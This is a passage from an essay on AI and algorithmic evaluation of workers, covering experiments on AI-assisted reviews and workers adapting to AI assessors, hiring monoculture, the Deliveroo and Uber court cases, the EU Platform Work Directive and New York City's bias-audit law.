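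The rule keeps the most consequential judgement with a person who can be asked to explain it. But a written review can contain a judgement too. Suppose a manager pastes in notes about the patient agent, and the chatbot writes that she is "thorough but needs to improve her productivity". The manager thinks this sounds right and gives her three out of five. The manager chose the score, but the chatbot had already treated her twenty-minute call as a productivity problem.

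A manager who chose the score before opening the chatbot would avoid this. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), employment lawyer David Walton similarly advises employers to start with something a human has written and use AI to add to it, instead of giving AI notes and asking for a full review.

A model's standard can spread in at least four ways, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

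| Route | How the standard spreads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default rubric | A company buys software and keeps its built-in criteria | Inference from product descriptions |
| Edited draft | A manager starts from the model's text or rating and changes some of it | An experiment in a video game, plus companies' accounts |
| Adapting worker | People work or present themselves in the way they think the model rewards | Experiments, including a small field test |
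| Shared model | Many employers use the same or similar models | Field data on hiring games, plus a simulation with language models |

### The default rubric

Nora Jenkins Townson runs an external HR department for tech companies, and many start-ups have tried to sell her tools they say will fix performance reviews. She told Bloomberg that such tools don't work well until a company has a solid definition of success for each job (Carrier Management carries her comments). Companies without these definitions probably have the most to gain from software that supplies them, and are the least likely to notice when the supplied definitions don't suit them.

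Employers can appraise work by very different standards. Bersin recalls that Juniper, a technology company, once based 25% of an appraisal on job output and the rest on learning agility, relationships and alignment with its mission. No single default standard could suit both Juniper and a company that cares mostly about output.

Defaults can also be as small as a suggested prompt. Rippling's *Best AI prompts for writing better performance reviews* gives managers prompts to copy and paste, including one that checks a draft for "bias, assumptions, or subjective language". Removing bias is a good aim, but treating subjective language as a fault could favour whatever is easy to count. The check would pass "closed 40 tickets" but might flag "calms angry customers down", which may be the more important thing to know about a support agent.

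In February 2026, the software company Rival added a tool that drafts performance reviews from goals, feedback and past reviews. Rival's *PERFORM Release 2026.2* (2026) promises better "consistency across teams". The tool is off until an administrator enables it, so each company has to decide to use it, but enabling it could change how hundreds of managers write.

These product descriptions show that default criteria could spread a vendor's standard. Finding out how often they do would require knowing how many employers replace them and whether the employers' ratings change as a result.

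### The draft a manager edits

In Houston, principals had reasons to match their ratings to a formula. A manager who starts from an AI rating might match it even without pressure from superiors, just because it is already on the screen.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in the video game Minecraft (*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, 2025). They had 382 people try to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated the worker "beginner", "intermediate" or "advanced", and the worker received a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Some workers had a human manager, some had an AI, and some had a human who saw the AI's recommendation before rating them.

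| Rating | Human alone | Human who saw the AI's recommendation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| Intermediate | 32% | 52% | 88% |
| Advanced | 46% | 31% | 1% |

With the AI's advice, the share of "advanced" ratings fell from 46% to 31%, about a third of the way to the AI's own 1%. This is consistent with managers adjusting towards the AI, but the researchers found no credible difference between advised and unadvised managers in how often they rated workers above or below the workers' own assessments of their skill. Average pay fell only from 29 to 26 cents a round, which could also be chance. The clearest difference was that workers with advised managers earned less relative to what their own assessments would have paid them.

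The AI in this experiment followed evaluation principles that people had defined, and the researchers had fitted it to human ratings, but it almost never rated anyone as advanced. An employer could similarly approve every criterion in a rubric and still get much harsher ratings than it expected.

Workers whose manager had AI advice saw only a label saying that their manager was a human player, so they could not know that they might also need to challenge the AI's judgement. An employee reading a polished review may be in the same position.

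The experiment is a limited guide to offices because its managers were players who had finished a training task quickly, had no continuing relationship with the workers, and could not talk with them. A real manager knows more about the employee and may feel more confident about overruling the software, but may also have many reviews to finish in a short time.

Software can also influence managers by determining what they read. At Tailor Brands, which scores every support ticket with AI, managers typically review each agent's highest- and lowest-scoring tickets, as Sweeney reports in *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (2026). This should catch some serious errors at either end of the scale. But suppose an agent handles 40 tickets in a week and the manager reads the top three and the bottom three. If the AI gives a superb reply a middling score, that reply will be among the 34 the manager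 doesn't open.

Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that if the input to an evaluation is flawed, every later employment decision "inherits that bias". For example, a manager who rereads last year's review before recommending a promotion may not remember that a chatbot wrote part of it.

### Workers who write for the machine

Workers may change what they do as soon as they learn that an AI will judge them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested this in *When an AI Judges Your Work* with image captioning, which some people do for a living.

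The researchers recruited 208 Americans online in November 2024 and asked each to caption 20 everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long and would be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. The researchers told 103 participants that a human would grade their work and 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image earned its writer a dollar.

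Afterwards, both ChatGPT (using the model GPT-4o) and three graduate students graded all the captions, whoever the participants had been writing for.

| | Writing for a human | Writing for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
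| Average grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People writing for ChatGPT produced more text in less time and pasted twice as often. The researchers used pasting as a sign of outside help. ChatGPT rated these people's captions worse, while the students rated them slightly better, though that result comes from only two of the three students.

After adjusting for length, both sets of grades were higher for the work people had done for a human. An extra 100 characters raised the students' grade by about one point, so the ChatGPT group's additional 22 characters were worth roughly 0.22 points. Subtracting that turns the group's lead of 0.10 into a deficit of about 0.12. ChatGPT's own grades rose by half a point per 100 characters, so the same adjustment widens the group's deficit in those grades from 0.27 to about 0.38.

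Whether this is a loss depends on what the employer wants. The evaluator affected how much people wrote, so comparing captions of equal length leaves out part of its effect. An employer who agrees with the students and likes longer captions might be satisfied with the ChatGPT group's work. The differences in length and pasting are easier to interpret because they don't depend on anyone's taste in captions.

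Outside tools don't explain the lower quality, since the students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. When asked, 13 participants said they had used something like ChatGPT. The researchers then offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 predicted that it would.

Almog and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected a human to prefer concise, polished writing. If they did, they were wrong, because the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. Pride may also have mattered, since people said a high score from a human would make them happier than one from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale).

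Saving time and money gives employers an obvious reason to accept some loss of quality. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, and writing and running the code took a day. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

### How a mistaken belief becomes a standard

The captions experiment does not show which qualities people think an AI will rate highly. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) consistently found, across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, that people who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

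In one of the studies, the researchers advertised two identical event planner jobs on Upwork, one with an AI assessing applications and the other with a human. They asked the 278 applicants to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Applicants to the AI-assessed job rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for the human-assessed job. The researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advert, so this is weaker evidence than their controlled experiments.

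In one of those experiments, people applying to join a paid research pool ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 (all at the top) and 26 (all at the bottom). The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person, a small shift roughly equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

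The researchers also tested whether beliefs about AI caused the shift. Before the ranking task, they asked some participants to write about why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants ranked the analytical attributes even lower than did people who expected a human assessor. The algorithm was the same, so the change came from what people believed about it.

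Workers who guess at a model's standard can end up following one that neither their employer wants nor the model applies. Suppose a support desk uses a model that, like Talent Signal's advice, favors acknowledging customers' emotions. The agents know only that "AI scores your chats". They assume it rewards logic, so they cut the sympathy and send numbered steps. Customers get colder replies, and the agents' scores fall.

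A system that learns from high performers could then make the belief true. If the best agents also start writing in numbered steps, the software may learn to associate numbered steps with good agents and begin to reward that style. This loop is a conjecture, but it requires only the behaviour Goergen and colleagues observed and the method Bersin describes.

The effect could also change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that accepts only candidates who score above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking. They calculated that 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. Some of them might have scored above 6 anyway, because answers to the same questions vary from one survey to the next.

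Telling people that a human will make the final decision reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. In another ranking experiment, the median was 18 with an AI assessor, 20 with a human, and 19 when an AI handled the early stages and a human made the final choice. So a rule like JPMorgan's might not stop employees from writing for a chatbot if they expect their manager to use one.

Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, told the University of St.Gallen that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". But the studies measured how people described themselves over a few minutes or days, so they couldn't detect a lasting change of character.

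Anne-Kathrin Klesse advises employers to tell candidates which criteria the AI uses, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Some candidates would try to game those criteria, but TalentFinder's freelancers tried to do so even though they could only guess what the criteria were.

### When many employers share a model

If a manager underrates an employee, the employee can look for another job, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same model. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture".

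The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022 to 156 employers, all clients of a company called pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the client's current employees, and the model recommended or rejected each applicant. These were not language models, and they didn't assess anybody's work.

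Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, and of those who applied for four, 10% were rejected from all four. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. If each decision had been an independent draw at that rate, about 3% of the people who applied for four positions (0.42⁴) and fewer than one in 5,000 of those who applied for ten (0.42¹⁰) would have been rejected every time. The researchers repeated the calculation using each position's own rejection rate and also found that more people were rejected from every position than chance would produce.

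Sometimes the cause was that different employers used the same model, which gave an applicant the same score each time. Employers shared 42 of the models, but few applicants were scored by the same one twice. More often, different models used the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days, and weighted them in similar ways.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment involving 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Blanket rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But its designers had made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and ten independent human recruiters might all reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of the pymetrics applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how much of the pattern came from shared software and how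 much from recruiters' software correctly agreeing about applicants.

The researchers ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 of pymetrics' models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. In a simulation where people applied more widely to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

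Using different language models may not solve the problem, because their judgments tend to agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none, and when all the firms used the same model, the share was even higher. Some of the agreement between models may reflect real differences between applicants.

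### Does a shared model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people worry too much about exclusion. Suppose two firms each hire one person from a pool of Ana, Ben and Cara, and both use the same ranking. The first firm takes Ana, who is ranked top. The second takes Ben, although the first had passed him over. Cara gets no job, but one of the three would have missed out whatever rankings the firms used. When the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture changes who misses out but not how many people do.

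This is a good reply to the claim that shared software causes unemployment, but it is less reassuring about how the harm is distributed over time. If 100 people competed for 90 one-year jobs five years in a row, one unchanging ranking would leave the same ten people jobless for all five years. If the rankings changed completely every year, up to 50 people could lose one year each. Most people would probably recover much more easily from one jobless year than from five.

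The argument also doesn't carry over easily to performance ratings, because a company can label any number of employees "pay attention" and no rule guarantees that a certain number will pass. Someone who falls below the threshold at one employer may fall below it again at another that uses the same threshold.

Applying this to employees is still an inference from hiring. An engineer could move from one Talent Signal customer to another and get the same poor label without the companies exchanging any information, because the same software would be evaluating the same style of code. The risk is lower if the second employer uploads a different rubric or gives the engineer different work, if a manager overrules the label, or if the engineer has learned from the first job.

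### The case against human reviewers

Defenders of these tools point out that managers aren't neutral either. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg that bosses are prone to bias and faulty memory and may give too much weight to recent events. According to Carrier Management, he thinks AI can often be more objective. The same article quotes Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the finance company Ramp. He would feel bad if an AI simply graded him, but also if a manager with only a few hours to spare based his review on the 2% of his work they had read.

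There is good evidence that human graders are inconsistent. The three students in the captions experiment disagreed about which group had done better, even with identical instructions, and examiners disagreed over the same German law exams. An employee's rating can therefore depend heavily on who the manager is.

The evidence that AI is less biased is weaker. Bersin argues that Talent Signal is less biased than managers, who favour people they see often, and notes that it receives no data on age or gender. But pymetrics' games didn't collect demographic information either, and the company tried to remove bias from its models. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately,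 about 11% of them fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

Consistency is an advantage only if the standard is fair. Bloomberg Government reports Hicks's warning that if a company's past reviews scored one racial group more harshly, an AI trained on them could learn to do the same, and do it more consistently than a human would. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

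Workers may also prefer an impartial machine to a boss they distrust. Sweeney describes a study co-authored by Ashley Sauciuc, an accounting professor at Indiana University, on how people respond to negative evaluations. Employees from underrepresented minority groups put in more effort afterwards if the evaluation came from AI instead of a human manager, while white men did the opposite. This shows a difference in trust, which is a separate question from accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' game, workers with one of the AI managers earned 40% less than those with human managers but didn't feel they were treated less fairly.

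In most companies, a manager sees the model's output before deciding. Studies of this arrangement in hiring disagree. Bommasani and colleagues cite some in which following an algorithm's recommendations led firms to better or less conventional candidates, and one in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. A company could test its own reviews by having a random half of its managers record their ratings before they see the model's. It could then check whether the other half's ratings are closer to the model's and whether they show wider gaps between groups of employees.

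## Deliveroo and Uber in European courts

In Europe, some workers have asked courts to limit the software that rates them. Three unions in Bologna sued Deliveroo under discrimination law over the score it used to allocate shifts. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, used data protection law to find out how software had rated them and, in some cases, removed them from the app.

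### Deliveroo's Monday queue

Deliveroo let its riders in Italy book their working hours a week ahead, in an order based on their statistics. The calendar opened on Mondays at 11 a.m. for the 15% of riders with the best statistics, at 3 p.m. for the next 25%, and at 5 p.m. for everyone else, who chose from what was left. The Bologna court (Tribunale di Bologna) described the system in an order of 31 December 2020.

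Two measures, reliability and participation, determined a rider's place in the queue. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session, didn't cancel it and didn't log in within the first 15 minutes. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone. Participation counted how often a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when demand for takeaways peaks. Deliveroo calculated both over the rider's last 14 working days. It told the court that late cancellations made no difference, but it warned riders on its website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower their statistics.

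Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, said he could book up to 40 hours a week when he was in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. After he cancelled some weekend sessions late, his reliability fell from 86% to 81% and he dropped from the second group to the third. By his own figures, this reduced the hours he could book by at least 11 a week. He was only one rider, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that the first group had a better choice of sessions.

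### Four riders who miss the same number of shifts

Suppose four riders each book ten sessions and miss two. One is on strike, one has flu, one oversleeps, and one can't log in because Deliveroo's system has crashed. If the software only counts missed sessions, all four have a reliability of 80%.

Deliveroo didn't treat all four alike, though. Its internal procedures recognised two excuses: a system crash and an accident that stopped a rider from working consecutive shifts. In those cases the company could run a program that simulated the rider's attendance.

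| Reason for missing two sessions | Counting absences only | Deliveroo's practice | Excusing proven strikes and illness too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Flu | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Overslept | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| System crash | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Deliveroo argued that it did not know, and did not want to know, why riders missed sessions. The judge, Chiara Zompì, answered that the company could consider the reasons when it wanted to, so accepting its own technical failures as an excuse but refusing every other was a deliberate choice. In effect, the company had decided to penalise riders for having flu or going on strike.

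A rider who joined a strike by skipping a two-hour session and fell from the second group to the third would lose two hours' work that day and, on Prisco's figures, another 11 or more the following week. Because the groups were fixed shares of all riders, a strike in which everyone missed the same proportion of sessions would not have changed their ranking. The penalty fell on riders who struck while others worked, so it probably deterred the first few strikers most. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work.

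### Why Deliveroo lost

Zompì found indirect discrimination, in which a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects people's "personal beliefs" at work, and the country's highest court had already held that these include trade union beliefs. Her main finding concerned strikers, but she applied the same reasoning to riders who were ill, disabled or looking after a sick child.

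The unions did not have to identify a particular rider who had lost work. Once they had shown facts suggesting discrimination, Deliveroo had to justify the system. It never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics, and Zompì counted this against the company.

Deliveroo raised several other defences:

- Booking was optional, because riders could also log in without a reservation. Zompì replied that this worked only where sessions were still free, and Prisco had never managed it.
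- A striking rider could log in and then refuse every order. But the rider would have to travel to the delivery zone first, and so turn up for work in order to strike.
- The algorithm that the unions blamed, known as Frank, only assigned orders. That didn't help, because the booking system used the statistics whatever Frank did.
- Riders were self-employed, so their reasons were none of Deliveroo's business. Zompì found that discrimination law protected them anyway.

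A rider could also have avoided the penalty by cancelling a day ahead, but then Deliveroo could have found a replacement and the strike would have had no effect.

Deliveroo had a legitimate interest in attendance. A customer waiting for dinner is no better off if the missing rider has flu, and some riders would presumably invent excuses. Zompì objected that a rider with a proven, legally protected reason had no way to use it, not that Deliveroo rewarded people who cancelled early. Deliveroo could have excused such riders and still kept its reliability score, leaving the rider who overslept at 80%.

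### What the unions won

Deliveroo had dropped the system before the ruling, and from 2 November 2020 riders' statistics no longer affected when they could book. Deliveroo asked the court to end the case for that reason, but Zompì refused because the company still denied any wrongdoing.

She couldn't order Deliveroo to change a rule it no longer used. Instead she ordered it to publish her decision on its website and in the platform's FAQ, to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000. The order awarded nothing to riders who had lost hours. The case had taken just over a year.

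Deliveroo dropped the ranking almost 11 months after the unions filed their lawsuit, which may have influenced the decision. But the company told TechCrunch that it no longer used this "historic optional booking model" in Italy or elsewhere, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Because Deliveroo abandoned the system in every market, it may have had reasons beyond the Italian case.

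The choice of discrimination law mattered because it covers self-employed people. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) points out that Zompì therefore didn't need to settle the long argument over whether riders are employees. In February 2021 a court in Florence did not regard the riders as employees, so it refused to let unions sue Deliveroo under a different law, which protects unions against employers.

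### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The Uber and Ola drivers started by asking for information. They relied on the GDPR, which gives people three relevant rights:

1. Under Article 15, they can get a copy of their personal data. They can also ask whether software has made an automated decision about them and get "meaningful information about the logic involved".
2. Under Article 20, they can get data they have provided in a form that another computer can read.
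3. Under Article 22, a company generally can't let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for instance when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but then the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the result.

Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands. They had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* describes the cases as strategic litigation, part of a wider effort by platform workers to resist the companies' control.

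Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its fraud software applied dozens of rules to find suspicious activity, and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, the team had instructions to consider facts beyond the software's output. In March 2021 a lower court accepted that people had been involved in these decisions.

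On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber said its risk team in Krakow had investigated every case by hand. But Uber had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the driver lost the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

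An interview is fairly weak evidence that a human made the decision, because a reviewer can listen and then do what the software suggests. Figures on how often reviewers disagree with the software would be more useful. If the software flags 1,000 drivers and is wrong about 50, careful reviewers should clear roughly that many. If reviewers never clear anyone, either the software makes no mistakes or the reviewers aren't finding them. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation.

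### Which scores counted as decisions

In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how the apps treated them from day to day. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*, the court found that several routine processes were automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. So a score could fall under Article 22 even if it didn't end anyone's contract.

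Both companies had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. A PDF didn't meet the requirement for machine-readable data. In the data-access case, Uber had one month to comply or risk a penalty, according to WageIndicator.

Uber had argued that explaining its fraud checks would help fraudsters avoid them and let competitors copy them. That worry is reasonable, and TalentFinder could have raised it about its secret rating. But the court held that Uber hadn't shown why it needed to refuse any explanation. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the order required Uber to tell the deactivated drivers which factors were behind the decision and how much weight each had.

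### What the drivers received

Six months later, two of the deactivated drivers still didn't have the explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The €584,000 equals 146 days at that rate. For a company of Uber's size, €4,000 a day may have been an acceptable price for keeping its fraud checks secret.

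In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers whom it had dismissed over irregular trips or for allegedly using software to manipulate the app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the court ruled by default because Uber did not appear, so the judgment is little evidence of how such a case would end if Uber contested it.

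In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating accounts automatically, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The decision covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, between 2018 and 2022.

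The appeal court had dealt with drivers whose cases somebody at Uber claimed to have reviewed, but the Dutch authority found no human involvement at all in its cases. The authority's fine doesn't compensate the drivers. Uber disputes the finding, saying that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber €825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that the company would appeal.

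| Case | Disclosure | Correction of an individual's record | Change of the rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo's ranking | The booking groups and measures came out in evidence, but not the exact formula | None | Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking | One year |
| Uber's fraud deactivations | Ordered for three drivers, two of whom were still waiting six months later | Left for drivers to pursue once they had an explanation | None ordered | Two years and seven months from the first ruling to the penalties |
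| Uber and Ola's data | Ordered, including information about ratings, prices and ride allocation | None ordered | None ordered | Two years from the first ruling to the appeal |
| The Dutch fine | The regulator published its findings | None | Uber faces a strong incentive to add human review | Six years from the complaint, with an appeal to come |

In a newer case, WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries to stop it from setting pay and allocating rides automatically. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, cites a preliminary estimate that the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% did, with an average loss of £5,337. Those averages seem to cover only the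 drivers who lost income, so they don't show how drivers as a whole fared. Uber's software may not explain the whole fall, since competition among more drivers could also reduce earnings.

### How credit scores widened the right to an explanation

The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost on both points. Because the court thought a person had been involved, it did not find that Uber had wrongly refused to explain the software. Metikoš (2023) discusses whether the right to an explanation covers only the fully automated decisions described in Article 22. If it does, a company can avoid explaining how its software calculates a score by adding a human reviewer, even one who relies heavily on that score.

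Two later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make this harder. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Somebody refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated their score. SCHUFA said it only supplied the number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had used a credit assessment from the firm to refuse someone a contract costing €10 a month. The court said the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. For Prisco, that could have meant learning how many fewer late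 cancellations would have kept him in the second group. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

An employee could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that a vendor's performance score is itself a decision if managers nearly always follow it. Courts might not extend the ruling that far. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas Uber ran both the software and the team that reviewed its results.

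### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees, but only if they work through a digital platform. An Amazon picker or a call-centre agent has to rely on the GDPR and, from December 2027, on the AI Act's rules for systems that evaluate workers.

The directive requires platforms to tell workers what kinds of decisions their systems make or support, the main parameters those systems use and how important each one is. TalentFinder's freelancers never had that information. Workers' representatives must get a more detailed account, including before a platform introduces a system or changes it significantly. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay, within reasonable limits, for an expert to help their representatives.

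A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account. The platform also has to employ enough people with the training and authority to overrule the software, and can't punish them for doing so. That addresses a weakness in Houston, where principals had reasons to agree with the formula. At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, if necessary by changing the system or dropping it.

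Workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that software made or supported. Covering supported decisions would help the driver who had the interview, because involving a human reviewer no longer removes this right. Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, so one successful complaint could change the rule for all workers.

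Two weeks is quick compared with the Amsterdam cases but slow for a system like Deliveroo's. A rider who dropped to the third group on a Monday and complained that afternoon could miss the best sessions again the next Monday before getting an answer.

The directive also bans platforms from using personal data to predict whether workers will take collective action, or to infer whether they belong to a union. Neither ban would have applied to Deliveroo's ranking, which penalised strikers without identifying them. To excuse a striker, a platform has to learn why that person was absent. It can learn this without inferring anything if riders can give their reasons to someone who has the authority to restore their score.

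EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't sue a private company for breaking one until national law contains the same duty. The GDPR applies directly, so the drivers in Amsterdam didn't have to wait for a national law.

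## New York City's bias audits and an audit run by workers

New York City requires employers to have some hiring and promotion tools audited for bias before using them, whereas Deliveroo's riders and Uber's drivers went to court after they lost work because of software. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software.

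### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, label or rank people, if an employer uses it to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It doesn't cover software used only to set bonuses, assign shifts or choose whom to dismiss. A company might need an audit if it used labels like Talent Signal's to shortlist people for promotion, but not if it used them only to decide whom to coach.

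The city's rules narrow this further. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement

If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a promotion decision, and an interview and a manager's recommendation 30% each, the tool needs an audit. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the tool, 34% for the interview and 33% for the recommendation, the tool probably doesn't need one. Official weights can also be misleading, as they were in Houston wherever principals copied the formula.

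The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city doesn't license or approve auditors. Employers must get a new audit every year and post a summary on their website, including where the data came from, how many people were in each group, and how each group fared. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

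### Calculating the impact ratio

Auditors compare groups using the impact ratio, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines in two ways. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group.

Suppose a company considers 100 men and 100 women from its support desk for promotion to team leader, and a tool puts 50 of the men and 45 of the women through to an interview:

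- selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 50%
- selection rate for women: 45 / 100 = 45%
- impact ratio for women: 45% / 50% = 0.90

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the data and replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose the tool scores the same 200 agents on a 100-point scale and the median is 60. If 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above 60, the impact ratio for women is 48% / 52%, or 0.92.

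But the company may have only 20 posts to fill. If 15 men and five women score above 80 and the company promotes those 20, it promotes 5% of the women and 15% of the men, a ratio of 0.33. The required calculation still gives 0.92. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic cut-off for this reason and recommend that auditors also measure gaps at other points in the range of scores.

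Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, although American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb. The city says in its guidance that the law doesn't require employers to act on an audit's results. An employer whose tool scored 0.33 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

### Passing with an irrelevant standard

Suppose the tool that put 50 men and 45 women through picked them because they begin their emails with "Hi" instead of "Hello". Suppose also that 40 of the men and 40 of the women would make good team leaders, and that how they greet customers does not affect whether they would.

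| | Considered | Put through | Good leaders among those put through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Women | 100 | 45 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 95 | 38 |

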